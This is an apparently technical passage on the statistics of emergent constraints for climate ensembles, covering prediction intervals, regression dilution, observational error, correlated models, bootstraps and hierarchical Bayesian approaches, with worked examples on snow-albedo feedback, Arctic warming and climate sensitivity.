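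The corrected slope is still the better estimate of the true slope. The uncorrected slope is off by 0.67 on average, and standard errors don't account for that bias. But the correction's advantage shrinks as the ensemble gets smaller. By the same approximation, the two estimates have equal typical errors at about ten models, the lower end of the usual range for climate ensembles. With fewer models, the uncorrected slope tends to be closer to the true slope.

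## Theory: what a least-squares interval counts when there are few models

A small ensemble leaves the fitted line uncertain even when every predictor value is exact. Least squares has a standard prediction interval that allows for this. For a target with predictor $x^*$ it is

$$\hat y \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x^*-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}}, \qquad S_{xx}=\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2$$

where $\hat y$ is the height of the fitted line at $x^*$. Here $x_i$ stands for the recorded predictor of model $i$.

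### The terms of the formula

$s$ estimates $\sigma$, the scatter about the line, and $s^2$ is the sum of the squared residuals divided by $n-2$. The divisor is $n-2$ because fitting two coefficients brings the line closer to the points. With only two models, the line would pass through both points and the residuals would be zero.

The 1 under the root represents the target's own scatter, which adding models does not reduce. The term $1/n$ is the uncertainty in the height of the line at the centre of the ensemble, $\bar x$. The last term comes from uncertainty in the slope. An error in the slope shifts the prediction in proportion to the target's distance from $\bar x$, so this term grows with the square of that distance.

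The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution to allow for the error in $s$. With 7 models, a 95% interval for $\sigma$ runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times $s$, and $t$ is 2.57. With 25 models, the interval runs from 0.78 to 1.40 times $s$, and $t$ is 2.07, not far above the normal value of 1.96.

For a target two standard deviations above the ensemble mean, the last term is $4/(n-1)$. With 7 models, the root is $\sqrt{1+0.143+0.667}=1.345$, and multiplying by 2.57 gives a half-width of 3.46$s$. With 25 models, the same steps give 2.27$s$. If the line and the scatter were known exactly, the half-width would be only 1.96$s$.

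| Models | $t$ | Half-width at the ensemble mean | Half-width two standard deviations above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.57 | 2.75$s$ | 3.46$s$ |
| 10 | 2.31 | 2.42$s$ | 2.87$s$ |
| 16 | 2.14 | 2.21$s$ | 2.47$s$ |
| 25 | 2.07 | 2.11$s$ | 2.27$s$ |
| 40 | 2.02 | 2.05$s$ | 2.15$s$ |
| Line and scatter known | 1.96 | 1.96$s$ | 1.96$s$ |

At 7 models, the multiplier and the root widen the interval by about the same amount. If an analyst ignored both and reported ±1.96$s$, the interval would cover such a target about 80% of the time with 7 models and 91% with 25, instead of 95%.

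In an ensemble of 7 models, a target two standard deviations from the mean probably lies outside the models' range. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a statistics course, allows the prediction interval formula only for predictor values within the range of the data. The slope term widens the interval outside that range, but it assumes the line stays straight there. The page also requires independent, normal errors of equal variance, and warns that the prediction interval depends much more on normality than the confidence band does.

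### Three shortcuts that narrow the interval

One mistake is to report the confidence band of the line as a prediction interval. The two formulas are the same except that the band's lacks the 1 under the root. At the mean predictor value of a 25-model ensemble, the 95% band is ±0.41$s$ and would contain a new response about 31% of the time. The mistake is less severe in smaller ensembles, and with 7 models the band would contain a new response 59% of the time.

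*Solar Cycle as a Distinct Line of Evidence* (2023), a preprint on the transient climate response, may report an interval that leaves out scatter around the fitted line. It derives a 5–95% band from 10,000 least-squares fits and labels the limits "prediction limits of the mean". If the fits capture only the uncertainty in the line, the real climate could easily lie outside the band. The preprint compares its result with a range of 1.0 to 2.3 °C from another constraint, but the comparison is fair only if both ranges allow for scatter.

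Another shortcut is to use the normal multiplier in place of $t$. Bracegirdle and Stephenson (2012), in *Higher precision estimates of regional polar warming by ensemble regression*, fitted a line across up to 24 climate models at each point of a map to predict future warming from present-day winter temperature. They used 1.96 for both kinds of interval, which they justified for "sufficiently large" ensembles. This lowers the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 94% with 24 models, but would lower it to 89% with 7.

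The choice between a normal and a t distribution matters more in the tails. Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018), in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*, included all three terms under the root but used a normal distribution with 16 models. They put the chance of an ECS above 4.5 K at less than 1%. This threshold lies about 2.7 standard deviations above their central estimate of 2.8 K. The normal distribution gives a probability of about 0.3% beyond that point, and the t distribution gives about 0.8%, which is still below 1% but much closer to it. Williamson, Cox and Huntingford acknowledge in a later paper, *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*, that the constraint does not carry over to CMIP6.

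The remaining shortcut is to use the measured $z$ in the formula as if it were the true $x^*$. Williamson and Sansom describe this as the usual practice.

### Integrating over the observational error

If the true predictor of the target is uncertain, the prediction should be an average over its possible values, each weighted by its probability:

$$p(y)=\int p(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the prediction for a target whose predictor is exactly $x$, and $p(x)$ describes what the measurement reveals about the predictor. Suppose that $p(x)$ is normal, with mean $z$ and variance $\sigma_z^2$. The mean of $y$ is then $\hat\beta_0+\hat\beta_1 z$. Its variance has two parts: the average variance at a fixed $x$, and the variance that arises because the height of the line changes as $x$ changes. Together they come to

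$$s^2\left(1+\frac1n+\frac{(z-\bar x)^2+\sigma_z^2}{S_{xx}}\right)+\hat\beta_1^2\sigma_z^2$$

The $\sigma_z^2$ inside the brackets, which is usually tiny, appears because an uncertain slope multiplies an uncertain predictor. In a large ensemble, everything in the brackets except the 1 is small, which leaves the familiar approximation $\sigma^2+\beta_1^2\sigma_z^2$.

With few models, $p(y\mid x)$ should be a t distribution, and the integral no longer has a simple form. The interval is still easy to find by simulation, which involves drawing a value of $x$ from $p(x)$, drawing a $y$ from the t distribution centred on the line at that $x$, repeating this many thousands of times, and reading the interval off the results. The same procedure works for the S-shaped curves of AI forecasting, where the approximation can mislead because a given error in $x$ matters most where the curve is steep and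 hardly at all near the ceiling. Similarly, Williamson and colleagues point out that a quadratic relationship gives a narrower prediction than a straight line when the observation falls on the shallow part of the curve.

The error variance $\sigma_z^2$ has to include internal variability as well as instrument error, because internal variability affects the real climate's record too. Williamson and colleagues add its variance to that of the measurement. They also warn that several satellite products may share a bias, in which case agreement among them is weak evidence of accuracy.

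Cox and colleagues did carry out the integration, but it contributed little. In Williamson and Sansom's refit of the same data, the slope is 12.06, the scatter is 0.59 K, and the observational error is 0.016 in the units of the predictor. The error therefore adds 12.06 × 0.016 = 0.19 K in quadrature, which raises the standard deviation by 5%, from 0.59 to 0.62 K.

It is not always so harmless. Dividing the added variance by the scatter variance gives, for a large ensemble with exact predictors,

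$$\frac{\beta_1^2\sigma_z^2}{\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_x^2}\cdot\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation across models. Suppose that the observational error is a third of the models' standard deviation. If $r^2$ is 0.5, including the error widens the interval by about 5%. If $r^2$ is 0.95, it widens it by about 76%. So the better a constraint looks on a scatterplot, the less one can afford to ignore observational error.

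Bracegirdle and Stephenson ignored this error because they judged it an order of magnitude smaller than the range across models. They cited biases of about 1 °C and sampling errors of 0.5 to 1.5 °C, compared with a range of about 20 °C over winter sea ice. But a range of 20 °C across two dozen models corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 5 °C. At one point near the Antarctic ice edge, they found an $r^2$ of 0.77. With that value and an error of 1.5 °C, the interval should be about 14% wider. This figure is rough and doesn't threaten their main results, but it shows that the error should be compared with the standard deviation across models rather than the range.

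### What the integration leaves out

The integration accounts for error in the target's predictor but not for noise in the ensemble's predictors. Through dilution, that noise still makes the slope too flat and $s$ too large, so the interval may include some of the noise twice.

The worked example from the previous section, with a true slope of 2 and a reliability of two thirds, shows both problems. For targets from the same population and with the same noise as the ensemble, the uncorrected 90% interval already has the right coverage. Adding $\hat\beta_1^2\sigma_z^2$ = 1.33² × 0.5 = 0.89 to the residual variance of 1.58 makes the interval 25% too wide and raises coverage to 96%. For targets from a population 3 units higher, coverage rises from 52% to only 68%, because the interval is still centred 2 units too low on average.

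The interval also leaves out discrepancy between the models and the real climate, because $p(y\mid x)$ comes entirely from the ensemble. Suppose the real climate's line could lie above or below the models' line by an amount with standard deviation $s$. For a target two standard deviations from the ensemble mean, the interval from 25 models would have to be 35% wider, and the residuals would not reveal this. In the published version of their paper, Williamson and Sansom state flatly that emergent constraints "underreport uncertainty", mainly because of uncertainties of this kind.

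### Related models count for fewer

All these formulas count $n$ models as $n$ independent pieces of evidence. Models that share code tend to miss the line in the same direction, which makes them worth less. Let $\bar r$ be the average correlation between the errors $e_i$ of two different models. The average of all $n$ errors then has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\bar r\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\bar r\right]$$

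With $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent models the variance would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

For 25 models with an average correlation of only 0.1, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 25/3.4, or about 7. Adding models with the same average correlation raises $n_{\text{eff}}$ by less and less, and it cannot exceed $1/\bar r$, which here is 10.

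The correlation here is between the models' residuals, not between their responses. Two models may predict similar warming because they have similar predictor values, and the regression already accounts for that. Bracegirdle and Stephenson prefer regression to a plain average of the models partly because it requires only the residuals to be independent.

As an extreme case, suppose an ensemble of 24 consists of 8 distinct models, each entered three times under different names. Each model has 2 copies of itself among the other 23, so $\bar r$ is 2/23, or 0.087, and the formula gives exactly 8. With $n$ = 24, standard software would report a half-width of 2.08$s$ for a target two standard deviations from the mean, where $s$ is the scatter estimated from the 8 distinct models. The correct half-width is 3.19$s$.

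Real ensembles are less tidy, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is only a guide to them, because its derivation concerns an average, not a slope. Suppose instead that all the models share one error equally, which in practice is a form of discrepancy. The shared error moves every point up or down by the same amount, so it doesn't change the slope or appear in the residuals, and the scatter $s$ is too small. With 25 models and a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, a nominal 95% interval extending two standard deviations either side would cover the target about 87% of the time, if the target's own error is as large as each model's but independent of the shared error.

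We cannot estimate $\bar r$ from the residuals of a single fit either. Least-squares residuals always sum to zero, so the average product of two different residuals is negative however closely the models are related. Estimating $\bar r$ requires other information, such as the models' code or their errors on other quantities.

Cox and colleagues dealt with the problem by using one model from each climate centre, which left 16 of the 39 available runs. Using all 39 gave a slightly weaker relationship and a very similar estimate. Williamson and colleagues caution that one model per centre may still overstate the effective number of models. They also note that closely related models sometimes have very different values of $x$ and $y$, so it is unclear how large the correction should be. A sensible check is to refit with one model per family and see how much the interval changes. The same check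 makes sense for language models, because developers often release several sizes trained on much the same data.

### Unequal variances and influential models

Williamson and Sansom point out that climate models are deterministic, so in the classical account the random scatter can only come from their starting conditions. Because the formula uses one value of $s$ everywhere, every model must also have the same variability. They doubt that many people would strongly defend these assumptions.

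Averaging more runs for some models than for others has a similar effect. In *On the Robustness of Emergent Constraints Used in Multimodel Climate Change Projections*, Bracegirdle and Stephenson repeated their Arctic analysis on a newer ensemble in which some models had 10 historical runs and others had 1. They averaged each model's runs and gave all the averages equal weight, even though a single run has ten times the noise variance of an average of 10.

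If the residual variance changes along the line, $s$ is an average that may be wrong near the target. If the residual standard deviation there is 1.5 times $s$, the nominal 95% interval covers the target only 81% of the time, even with a very large ensemble. In a large ensemble, the problem would be visible because the points would fan out. With 7 models, only two or three of them near the target, nobody can distinguish a real change in variance from chance.

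Single models can also dominate the fit. A model's leverage is the amount by which the fitted line moves, at that model's own predictor value, when its response rises by one unit:

$$h_i=\frac1n+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}$$

If six models have predictor values of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a seventh has a value of 10, the seventh has a leverage of 0.77. This means that any change in its outcome moves the fitted line at that point by 77% as much, so its residual will look small even if the model is badly wrong. With 24 models divided equally among the values 0 to 5 and one more at 10, the leverage of the model at 10 would still be 0.46.

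Bracegirdle and Stephenson found such a case in the older ensemble. At one Arctic location, one model's present-day winter temperature was about 20 °C below that of any other model. They removed it, citing its known failure to carry enough ocean heat towards the poles, which made it grow far too much sea ice. In the newer ensemble they used Cook's distance, which combines leverage with the size of the residual to measure how much the whole fit depends on one model. One of the 22 models accounted for much of the slope over the Bering Sea, and without it the slopes from the two ensembles agreed much better.

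A physical reason for removing a model matters because deleting one just for lying far from the line makes $s$ smaller and the interval narrower, even though the target might lie just as far from it. Keeping every model doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Climate constraint reflects forced signal*, a published comment on Cox and colleagues' constraint, objects that the result is sensitive to the choice of models.

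### What a bootstrap over models captures

The bootstrap seems to avoid many of these assumptions. It resamples $n$ models from the ensemble with replacement, refits the line and records its height at $x^*$. The spread of heights over thousands of repetitions estimates the uncertainty in the line without assuming normal errors or equal variances.

That spread is a confidence band. A prediction interval also requires adding a randomly drawn residual to each height, and allowing for observational error requires drawing a new value of $x$ each time. Even then, the bootstrap treats copies and near-copies as independent models, and it cannot sample a process that every model lacks. Every resample also uses the same noisy predictors, so the slopes still cluster around the diluted value. Increasing the number of resamples from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the calculation more precise but adds no information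 about the climate.

In small ensembles the method is unreliable even for the fitted line. A resample of 7 models contains on average 4.6 different ones, and each model is missing from about a third of the resamples. If the slope depends mainly on one model, the refitted slopes therefore fall into two groups, depending on whether that model was drawn. A common variant keeps the predictors fixed and resamples the residuals. Without a correction, its standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-2)/n}$, a shortfall of 15% for 7 models and 4% for 25.

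Bracegirdle and Stephenson used resampling to find how many models their method needed. They set aside one model as if it were the real climate, drew between 2 and 22 of the others with repeats allowed, and predicted the missing model's warming, repeating this 1,000 times for each number of draws. Over the Barents Sea, the typical error was very large with very few draws, because sometimes every draw was the same model and no line could be fitted. Regression beat the plain average of the models with more than 6 draws and stopped improving at about 12. In a region north-east of the Weddell Sea, where the relationship was much stronger, 3 draws were enough to beat the average and 6 gave nearly the full benefit.

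Their abstract accordingly reports that as few as six models can give maximum precision over the Southern Ocean. This holds for the typical error in predicting one climate model from others, but it does not mean that six models are enough for a trustworthy interval. By the formula, a 95% interval from six independent models needs a half-width of 3.90$s$ for a target two standard deviations from the mean.

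## Hierarchical and Bayesian models of the true predictor

A hierarchical model uses separate probability distributions to describe how measurements scatter around true values, how true predictors differ between models, and how the response depends on the true predictor. Fitting these together carries the uncertainty in each through to the prediction. Analysts must also state what they consider plausible for the target before they look at the measurement, an assumption that is left unstated in a least-squares fit.

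### An observation combined with the ensemble

Bowman, Cressie and colleagues (2018), in *A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints*, write the prediction as an average over the target's true predictor:

$$p(y^*\mid z)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*)\,p(x^*\mid z)\,dx^*$$

The previous section used the same kind of integral, with a normal distribution for $x^*$ centred on the measurement $z$. Bowman and colleagues instead use Bayes' theorem to get the distribution of $x^*$. Their prior is a normal distribution with the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$ of the climate model ensemble. They also assume that, given $x^*$, $z$ provides no further information about $y^*$.

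Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the measurement gives another normal distribution, with

$$E(x^*\mid z)=\mu+K(z-\mu),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(x^*\mid z)=(1-K)\sigma_x^2,\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2}$$

The weight $K$ is a reliability ratio for the target's measurement and depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio $\sigma_x^2/\sigma_z^2$. It shrinks the estimate towards the ensemble mean, as in regression to the mean.

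The response follows from the line across models. Its slope is $\rho\sigma_y/\sigma_x$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma_y$ the standard deviation of the response across the ensemble, and its residual variance is $(1-\rho^2)\sigma_y^2$. Putting the estimate of $x^*$ into the line gives

$$E(y^*\mid z)=\mu_y+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}\,K\,(z-\mu)$$

The variance is the residual variance plus the squared slope times the remaining variance of $x^*$. The terms combine into

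$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*\mid z)=\sigma_y^2\,(1-\rho^2K)$$

So only the product $\rho^2K$ determines how much a constraint narrows the ensemble's range. A correlation of 0.86 with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 narrows it about as much as a correlation of 0.61 with an exact measurement.

### The snow-albedo example

Bowman and colleagues applied these formulas to the snow-albedo feedback of Hall and Qu, using 25 CMIP5 models. Across the models, the spring feedback has a mean of −0.860 % per kelvin and a standard deviation of 0.244, and the feedback under climate change has a mean of −0.905 and a standard deviation of 0.317. The correlation between the two is 0.86. Satellite albedo measurements from 2001 to 2012, combined with air temperatures, give an observed spring value of −0.87 with an error of 0.04.

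The error is about a sixth of the spread across models, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 6.1², or about 37, and $K$ is 0.97. The observation lies almost exactly at the ensemble mean, so the predicted feedback under climate change, −0.916, is barely different from the models' average, but its standard deviation falls from 0.317 to 0.170.

Bowman and colleagues report that the observation narrows the 95% interval from (−1.425, −0.385) to (−1.25, −0.58). However, the first is a 90% interval, because it extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of its centre, while the second extends 1.96. A 95% interval from the models alone would run from about −1.53 to −0.28, so the observation shortens the 95% interval by 46%, rather than the 36% implied by the published intervals.

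A similar mix-up affects the reduction factors in the preprint. The variance falls to about 0.29 of its original value and the standard deviation to about 0.54. The text describes this as a variance reduction of roughly 30%, but the variance falls by about 70%. For a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, it gives the variance factor $1-\rho^2/2$ as 0.8, to be compared with 0.54. The expression equals 0.63, and 0.8 is its square root. These errors don't affect the formulas, but anyone who copies the factors should check whether they apply to the variance or the standard deviation.

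The calculation also treats the means, variances and correlation as known, though they are estimated from 25 models. Using a t distribution and allowing for the uncertainty in the fitted line would make the constrained interval 8 to 10% wider.

### A flat prior on the true predictor

An alternative is a flat prior, which treats every value of $x^*$ as equally plausible before the measurement. The estimate of $x^*$ is then $z$, with variance $\sigma_z^2$, and the prediction has the usual variance $\sigma^2+\beta_1^2\sigma_z^2$. The choice of prior makes little difference for the real snow measurement. To show when it matters, we can vary the measurement error in a hypothetical case where the satellites measured a spring feedback of −1.35, two standard deviations from the ensemble mean.

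| Error of the measurement | $K$ | Prediction, ensemble prior | Prediction, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.97 | −1.44 ± 0.17 | −1.45 ± 0.17 |
| 0.122 | 0.80 | −1.34 ± 0.20 | −1.45 ± 0.21 |
| 0.244 | 0.50 | −1.18 ± 0.25 | −1.45 ± 0.32 |
| 0.488 | 0.20 | −1.01 ± 0.29 | −1.45 ± 0.57 |

The ± figures are standard deviations. With the ensemble prior, a poorer measurement moves the prediction back towards the models' average of −0.905, and the standard deviation cannot exceed the ensemble's 0.317. With the flat prior, a poorer measurement leaves the prediction unchanged but increases its uncertainty. Once the measurement error equals the spread across models, the flat-prior interval is as wide as the ensemble's own range, and with a larger error it is wider than the range without any constraint.

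Which prior is better depends on whether the real climate resembles a draw from the population of models. If it does, ignoring the ensemble wastes information. But if the models share a bias, the ensemble prior pulls the estimate away from a valid observation towards the wrong value, with a narrow interval around the result. Cox and colleagues integrated over observational uncertainty, although Bowman and colleagues say their analysis leaves it out. Cox and colleagues centred the true predictor on the observation, without pulling it towards the models.

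Renoult, Annan and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian framework for emergent constraints*, consider the ensemble prior too restrictive for climate sensitivity. They note that the method is a single step of a Kalman filter, the standard way of updating a forecast with a new observation, and that it returns the models' distribution when the observation is uninformative. They tried it on seven models with simulations of the last ice age. The models alone gave an ECS of 1.7 to 4.5 K, and the filter narrowed this only to 1.8 to 4.1 K. Lewis (2020), in *Interactive comment on “A Bayesian framework for emergent constraints”*, agreed that the method almost rules out values beyond the models' range and called its premise very likely unrealistic. This objection is serious for a quantity such as ECS, where the worry is that the models may all be wrong in the same direction, but it matters much less for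 a well-measured snow feedback.

Bowman and colleagues also model measurement noise only for the target. They take the ensemble's slope and spread from the recorded predictors, as if these were exact. In the worked example from the theory of dilution, where the true slope is 2, the recorded predictors have variance 1.5 and the fitted slope is 1.33. For a target whose measurement has the same noise variance of 0.5, the formula gives $K$ = 0.75 and multiplies the already flattened slope by it. This shrinks the prediction twice for the same noise, giving an overall slope of 1.0 instead of the correct 1.33.

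### Repeated runs of each model

To avoid this, the ensemble needs its own measurement layer. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle, 2019) builds one from repeated runs. Runs of one model from different starting conditions differ only through internal variability, so their spread shows how large the noise is.

Their application predicts warming from present-day temperature. Let $w_{ir}$ be the historical temperature in run $r$ of model $i$, and $f_{ir}$ the temperature at the end of the century. In the notation used here, their model of the ensemble is

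$$w_{ir}\sim N(x_i,\ \sigma_{u,i}^2),\qquad f_{ir}\sim N(x_i+y_i,\ \varphi_i^2\sigma_{u,i}^2)$$

$$x_i\sim N(\mu,\ \sigma_x^2),\qquad y_i\mid x_i\sim N(\beta_0+\beta_1x_i,\ \sigma^2)$$

The upper line describes individual runs, with a factor $\varphi_i$ that lets a model's variability change in the future. The lower line describes the models' true climates. Sansom and colleagues include the slope $\beta_1$ only in the lower line because emergent relationships come from differences in how models represent physical processes, not from chaos within a run. The variances $\sigma_{u,i}^2$ have a common prior distribution, so the noise estimate for a model with a single run relies on data from models with several.

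The real climate has corresponding layers:

$$x^*\sim N(\mu,\ \kappa^2\sigma_x^2),\qquad y^*\mid x^*\sim N(\beta_0+\beta_1x^*,\ \kappa^2\sigma^2)$$

The factor $\kappa$ allows for discrepancy between the models and the real climate. A value of 1 treats the real climate as just another model, while a larger value lets it lie further from the models than they lie from one another. Sansom and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 1.2, following earlier work on surface temperature. If the measurement error equals the spread across models, raising $\kappa$ from 1 to 1.2 increases the weight on the observation from 0.50 to 0.59.

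The measurement $z$ differs from $x^*$ because of internal variability in the Earth's 30-year record and errors in instruments and data processing. Sansom and colleagues estimate the instrument and processing errors from the disagreement between four reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a weather model. They apply the same factor of 1.2 to allow for errors that all four reanalyses share.

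### Why noise can create a constraint

In this application the noise does something worse than flatten the slope. Warming is the future temperature minus the historical one, so chance cold in the historical run makes the starting point too low and the warming too large. The noise therefore enters both axes, with opposite signs. If every model has $R$ runs and the same variability $\sigma_u^2$, Sansom and colleagues show that least squares gives on average

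$$\frac{\beta_1\sigma_x^2-\sigma_u^2/R}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_u^2/R}=\lambda\beta_1-(1-\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the reliability ratio of the averaged runs. Sansom and colleagues describe the bias as being towards zero, as in ordinary regression dilution, but their formula shows that it pulls the slope towards −1. For a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5 per run, the fitted slopes would be as follows.

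| True slope | Fitted slope, one run per model | Fitted slope, five runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.73 | −0.64 |
| 0 | −0.33 | −0.09 |
| 0.4 | −0.07 | 0.27 |

With one run per model, noise produces a slope of −0.33 when there is no true relationship, and it hides a true positive one. A researcher who knew only that noise in a predictor shrinks slopes toward zero would conclude that the true slope is steeper than −0.33. Averaging runs reduces the bias, and the hierarchical model removes the rest if the fluctuations in the two periods are independent, which seems reasonable for periods almost a century apart.

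### Warming in the Arctic

Sansom and colleagues applied the model to winter temperatures north of 45°N, comparing 1975–2005 with 2069–2099 under a medium-emissions scenario. From more than 40 CMIP5 climate models, they chose 13 that shared few components, with at most one from each modelling centre. These had 50 historical runs and 39 future runs in total. Each model had one to eight historical runs, and six had only one future run.

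The constraint reduced the standard deviation of the predicted warming by 20 to 30% around the edge of the sea ice, and lowered the predicted warming itself by up to 3 °C in the far north of Canada. The benefit is uneven, as the details from two places show (ranges are 90% intervals).

| | Near Devon Island, Canada | North of Svalbard |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming across models | 6.6 °C (5.1 to 8.0) | 10.5 °C (7.7 to 13.3) |
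| Slope of warming on present temperature | −0.6 (−0.8 to −0.3) | 0.4 (−0.2 to 1.0) |
| Real climate minus model average, present day | 3.7 °C (−1.1 to 8.4) | 3.0 °C (−2.7 to 8.2) |
| Effect of the constraint on the warming | −2.2 °C (−5.3 to 0.6) | +1.1 °C (−1.6 to 4.8) |

The slope near Devon Island is negative because models that are too cold today have too much sea ice, and they warm more when it melts. There the constraint cut the prediction's standard deviation from 3.9 to 3.2 °C. The interval for its effect still includes zero, mostly because the present climate of such a remote place is uncertain. The positive slope near Svalbard is less certain and narrows the prediction very little.

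The repeated runs mattered less than the method might suggest, because differences between models are much larger than internal variability, even in the Arctic, where that variability is large compared with other regions. Sansom and colleagues therefore concluded that dilution had probably not biased earlier Arctic studies much. Their slope in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska, was much greater than Bracegirdle and Stephenson's, and they traced the difference to the choice of models. They had left out four models, two far too warm and two far too cold, that all simulated similar warming and so had flattened the earlier line. Allowing for error in the observations shifted the predicted warming by up to 1 °C towards the models' average.

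As a check, they left out each model in turn and tested whether its warming was consistent with the predicted distribution. When they withheld only a model's future runs, two of the 2,880 grid boxes failed the test at the 10% level. About 288 would fail by chance if the test were exact, so it appears to be very conservative, and with 13 models it could detect only gross errors. The test also can't check the value of $\kappa$, because every target in it is a climate model.

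Sansom and colleagues treat the real climate as one more draw from the same population as the models. An older approach instead treats each model as the true climate plus an independent error. If the observation is as noisy as a single model and there are 13 models, the observation gets a weight of one half in Sansom and colleagues' approach and 1/14 in the older one. With enough models, the older approach would estimate the real climate to any desired precision, which can't be right when the models share errors.

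### Regressing the observable on climate sensitivity

Bowman and colleagues and Sansom and colleagues both keep the usual direction of regression, from the observable quantity to the unknown one. Renoult and colleagues reverse it. Their response $y$ is ECS and their predictor $x$ is the temperature change in the tropics at the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, around 21,000 years ago. They fit

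$$x_i=a+b\,y_i+\varepsilon_i$$

across models and use it as a likelihood, which states how probable the observed cooling would be for each possible value of ECS. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$p(y^*\mid z)\propto p(z\mid y^*)\,p(y^*)$$

The prior $p(y^*)$ is a distribution over ECS itself and need not come from climate models. Renoult and colleagues chose a Cauchy distribution truncated at zero, peaking at 2.5 K, with a 5–95% range of 0.5 to 28.7 K. The slope $b$ has a normal prior with mean −1 and the intercept $a$ has one with mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. The observed tropical cooling is 2.2 ± 0.7 K (5–95% range).

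Reversing the regression changes the line even without these priors. *Comment on Renoult et al* (Sansom and Williamson, 2020), a response to the preprint, lists the data needed to compute both versions. PMIP2 and PMIP3 are two generations of an international collection of simulations of past climates.

| Models | Correlation | Slope of ECS on temperature | Slope after reversing the regression | ECS at −2.2 K, usual direction | ECS at −2.2 K, reversed |
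|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMIP2 (7) | −0.75 | −1.20 | −2.13 | 2.8 K | 2.6 K |
| PMIP3 (7) | −0.13 | −0.15 | −9.14 | 3.5 K | −0.7 K |
| Both (14) | −0.51 | −0.73 | −2.83 | 3.1 K | 2.3 K |

The reversed columns use the reverse regression that served earlier as a bound, which here amounts to a flat prior on ECS. In the PMIP3 models, the predictor and ECS are almost uncorrelated, and the reversed line implies that doubling carbon dioxide would cool the planet. The usual line gives a plausible 3.5 K, but only because a nearly flat line returns the models' average ECS whatever the observation is.

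### Why the directions disagree

For a normal prior on ECS with mean $m$ and variance $V$, the reversed regression predicts

$$E(y^*\mid z)=m+\frac{bV}{b^2V+\tau^2+\sigma_z^2}\,(z-a-bm)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\varepsilon$. Set the observational error to zero and use the ensemble's own mean and variance of ECS for $m$ and $V$. The fraction then becomes the covariance divided by the variance of $x$, which is exactly the usual least-squares slope. Letting $V$ grow without limit turns it into $1/b$, the steeper slope in the table. An analyst who uses the reversed regression and takes the ensemble as the prior therefore gets the same answer as one who uses the ordinary regression.

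The dispute is about which relationship carries over from the models to the real climate. The usual direction assumes that climates with a given ice-age cooling would have the same distribution of ECS in reality as in the ensemble, while the reversed direction assumes that climates with a given ECS would have the same distribution of cooling. Both assumptions hold if the real climate is a typical member of the ensemble. If real ECS may lie outside the models' range, they can't both hold in general, and the ensemble data fit either one.

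Sansom and Williamson defend the usual direction of regression. They regard ECS as a property of the future climate and argue that making past temperatures depend on it reverses "time's arrow". They add that statisticians generally predict the quantity of interest from observables, and that the reversed direction would undermine attempts to give emergent constraints a causal basis.

*How to do emergent constraints properly* (2020), a blog post about the project, gives the plainest case for reversing the regression. Bayes' theorem uses the probability of an observation given the unknown, so a relationship across models should supply that probability. The post also objects that the usual direction puts the prior on the observable and leaves the prior on ECS as a by-product, which is awkward for anyone who already has an estimate of ECS from other evidence. Renoult and colleagues add the physical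 argument that ECS summarises how strongly a climate responds to forcing, so it should help to predict the cooling of an ice age, with everything else that affected the tropics left in $\varepsilon$.

For ECS, the reversed direction is better justified. Experimenters measure ECS by doubling or quadrupling carbon dioxide in a simulation, but the feedbacks that determine it were largely at work in the ice age too, so the reversed direction doesn't require a later event to affect an earlier one. In any case, regression equations describe conditional distributions and need not follow the order of events. The argument is weaker for constraints such as the snow-albedo feedback, where the observable and the response both result from the same process and neither determines the other.

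Reversing the regression makes the simulated temperatures the outcome, so their internal variability adds scatter but no longer flattens the slope. Errors in the models' ECS values now flatten it instead. These values usually come from extrapolating short simulations, and Williamson and colleagues cite work in which true equilibrium values were higher by a median of 17%. A uniform percentage shortfall would only rescale the line, but differences in the shortfall between models act as noise. Renoult and colleagues ignore errors in both the temperatures and the ECS values, judging them too small to matter.

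### What the explicit priors changed

The published 5–95% ranges for ECS differ mainly at the lower end. The second row from the bottom uses simulations of a warm period in the Pliocene, about 3 million years ago. The tropics were then an estimated 0.8 K warmer than before industrialisation, with an uncertainty of 1.6 K.

| Evidence | Usual regression | Reversed regression with priors |
|---|---|---|
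| Ice age, PMIP2 models | 1.0 to 4.5 K | 1.0 to 4.5 K |
| Ice age, PMIP3 models | 1.3 to 5.6 K | 0.7 to 5.5 K |
| Ice age, both sets | 1.4 to 4.6 K | 0.7 to 4.8 K |
| Pliocene, older models | 1.3 to 4.2 K | 0.5 to 5.0 K |
| Ice age and Pliocene, latest version of each model | – | 0.8 to 4.0 K |

Sansom and Williamson calculated the PMIP2 entry for the usual regression. The other figures come from the article by Renoult and colleagues, for which the journal later published a corrigendum. The methods agree when the correlation is strong, but the usual regression gives a higher lower bound when it is weak. Renoult and colleagues regard this higher bound as an artefact of the flat regression line.

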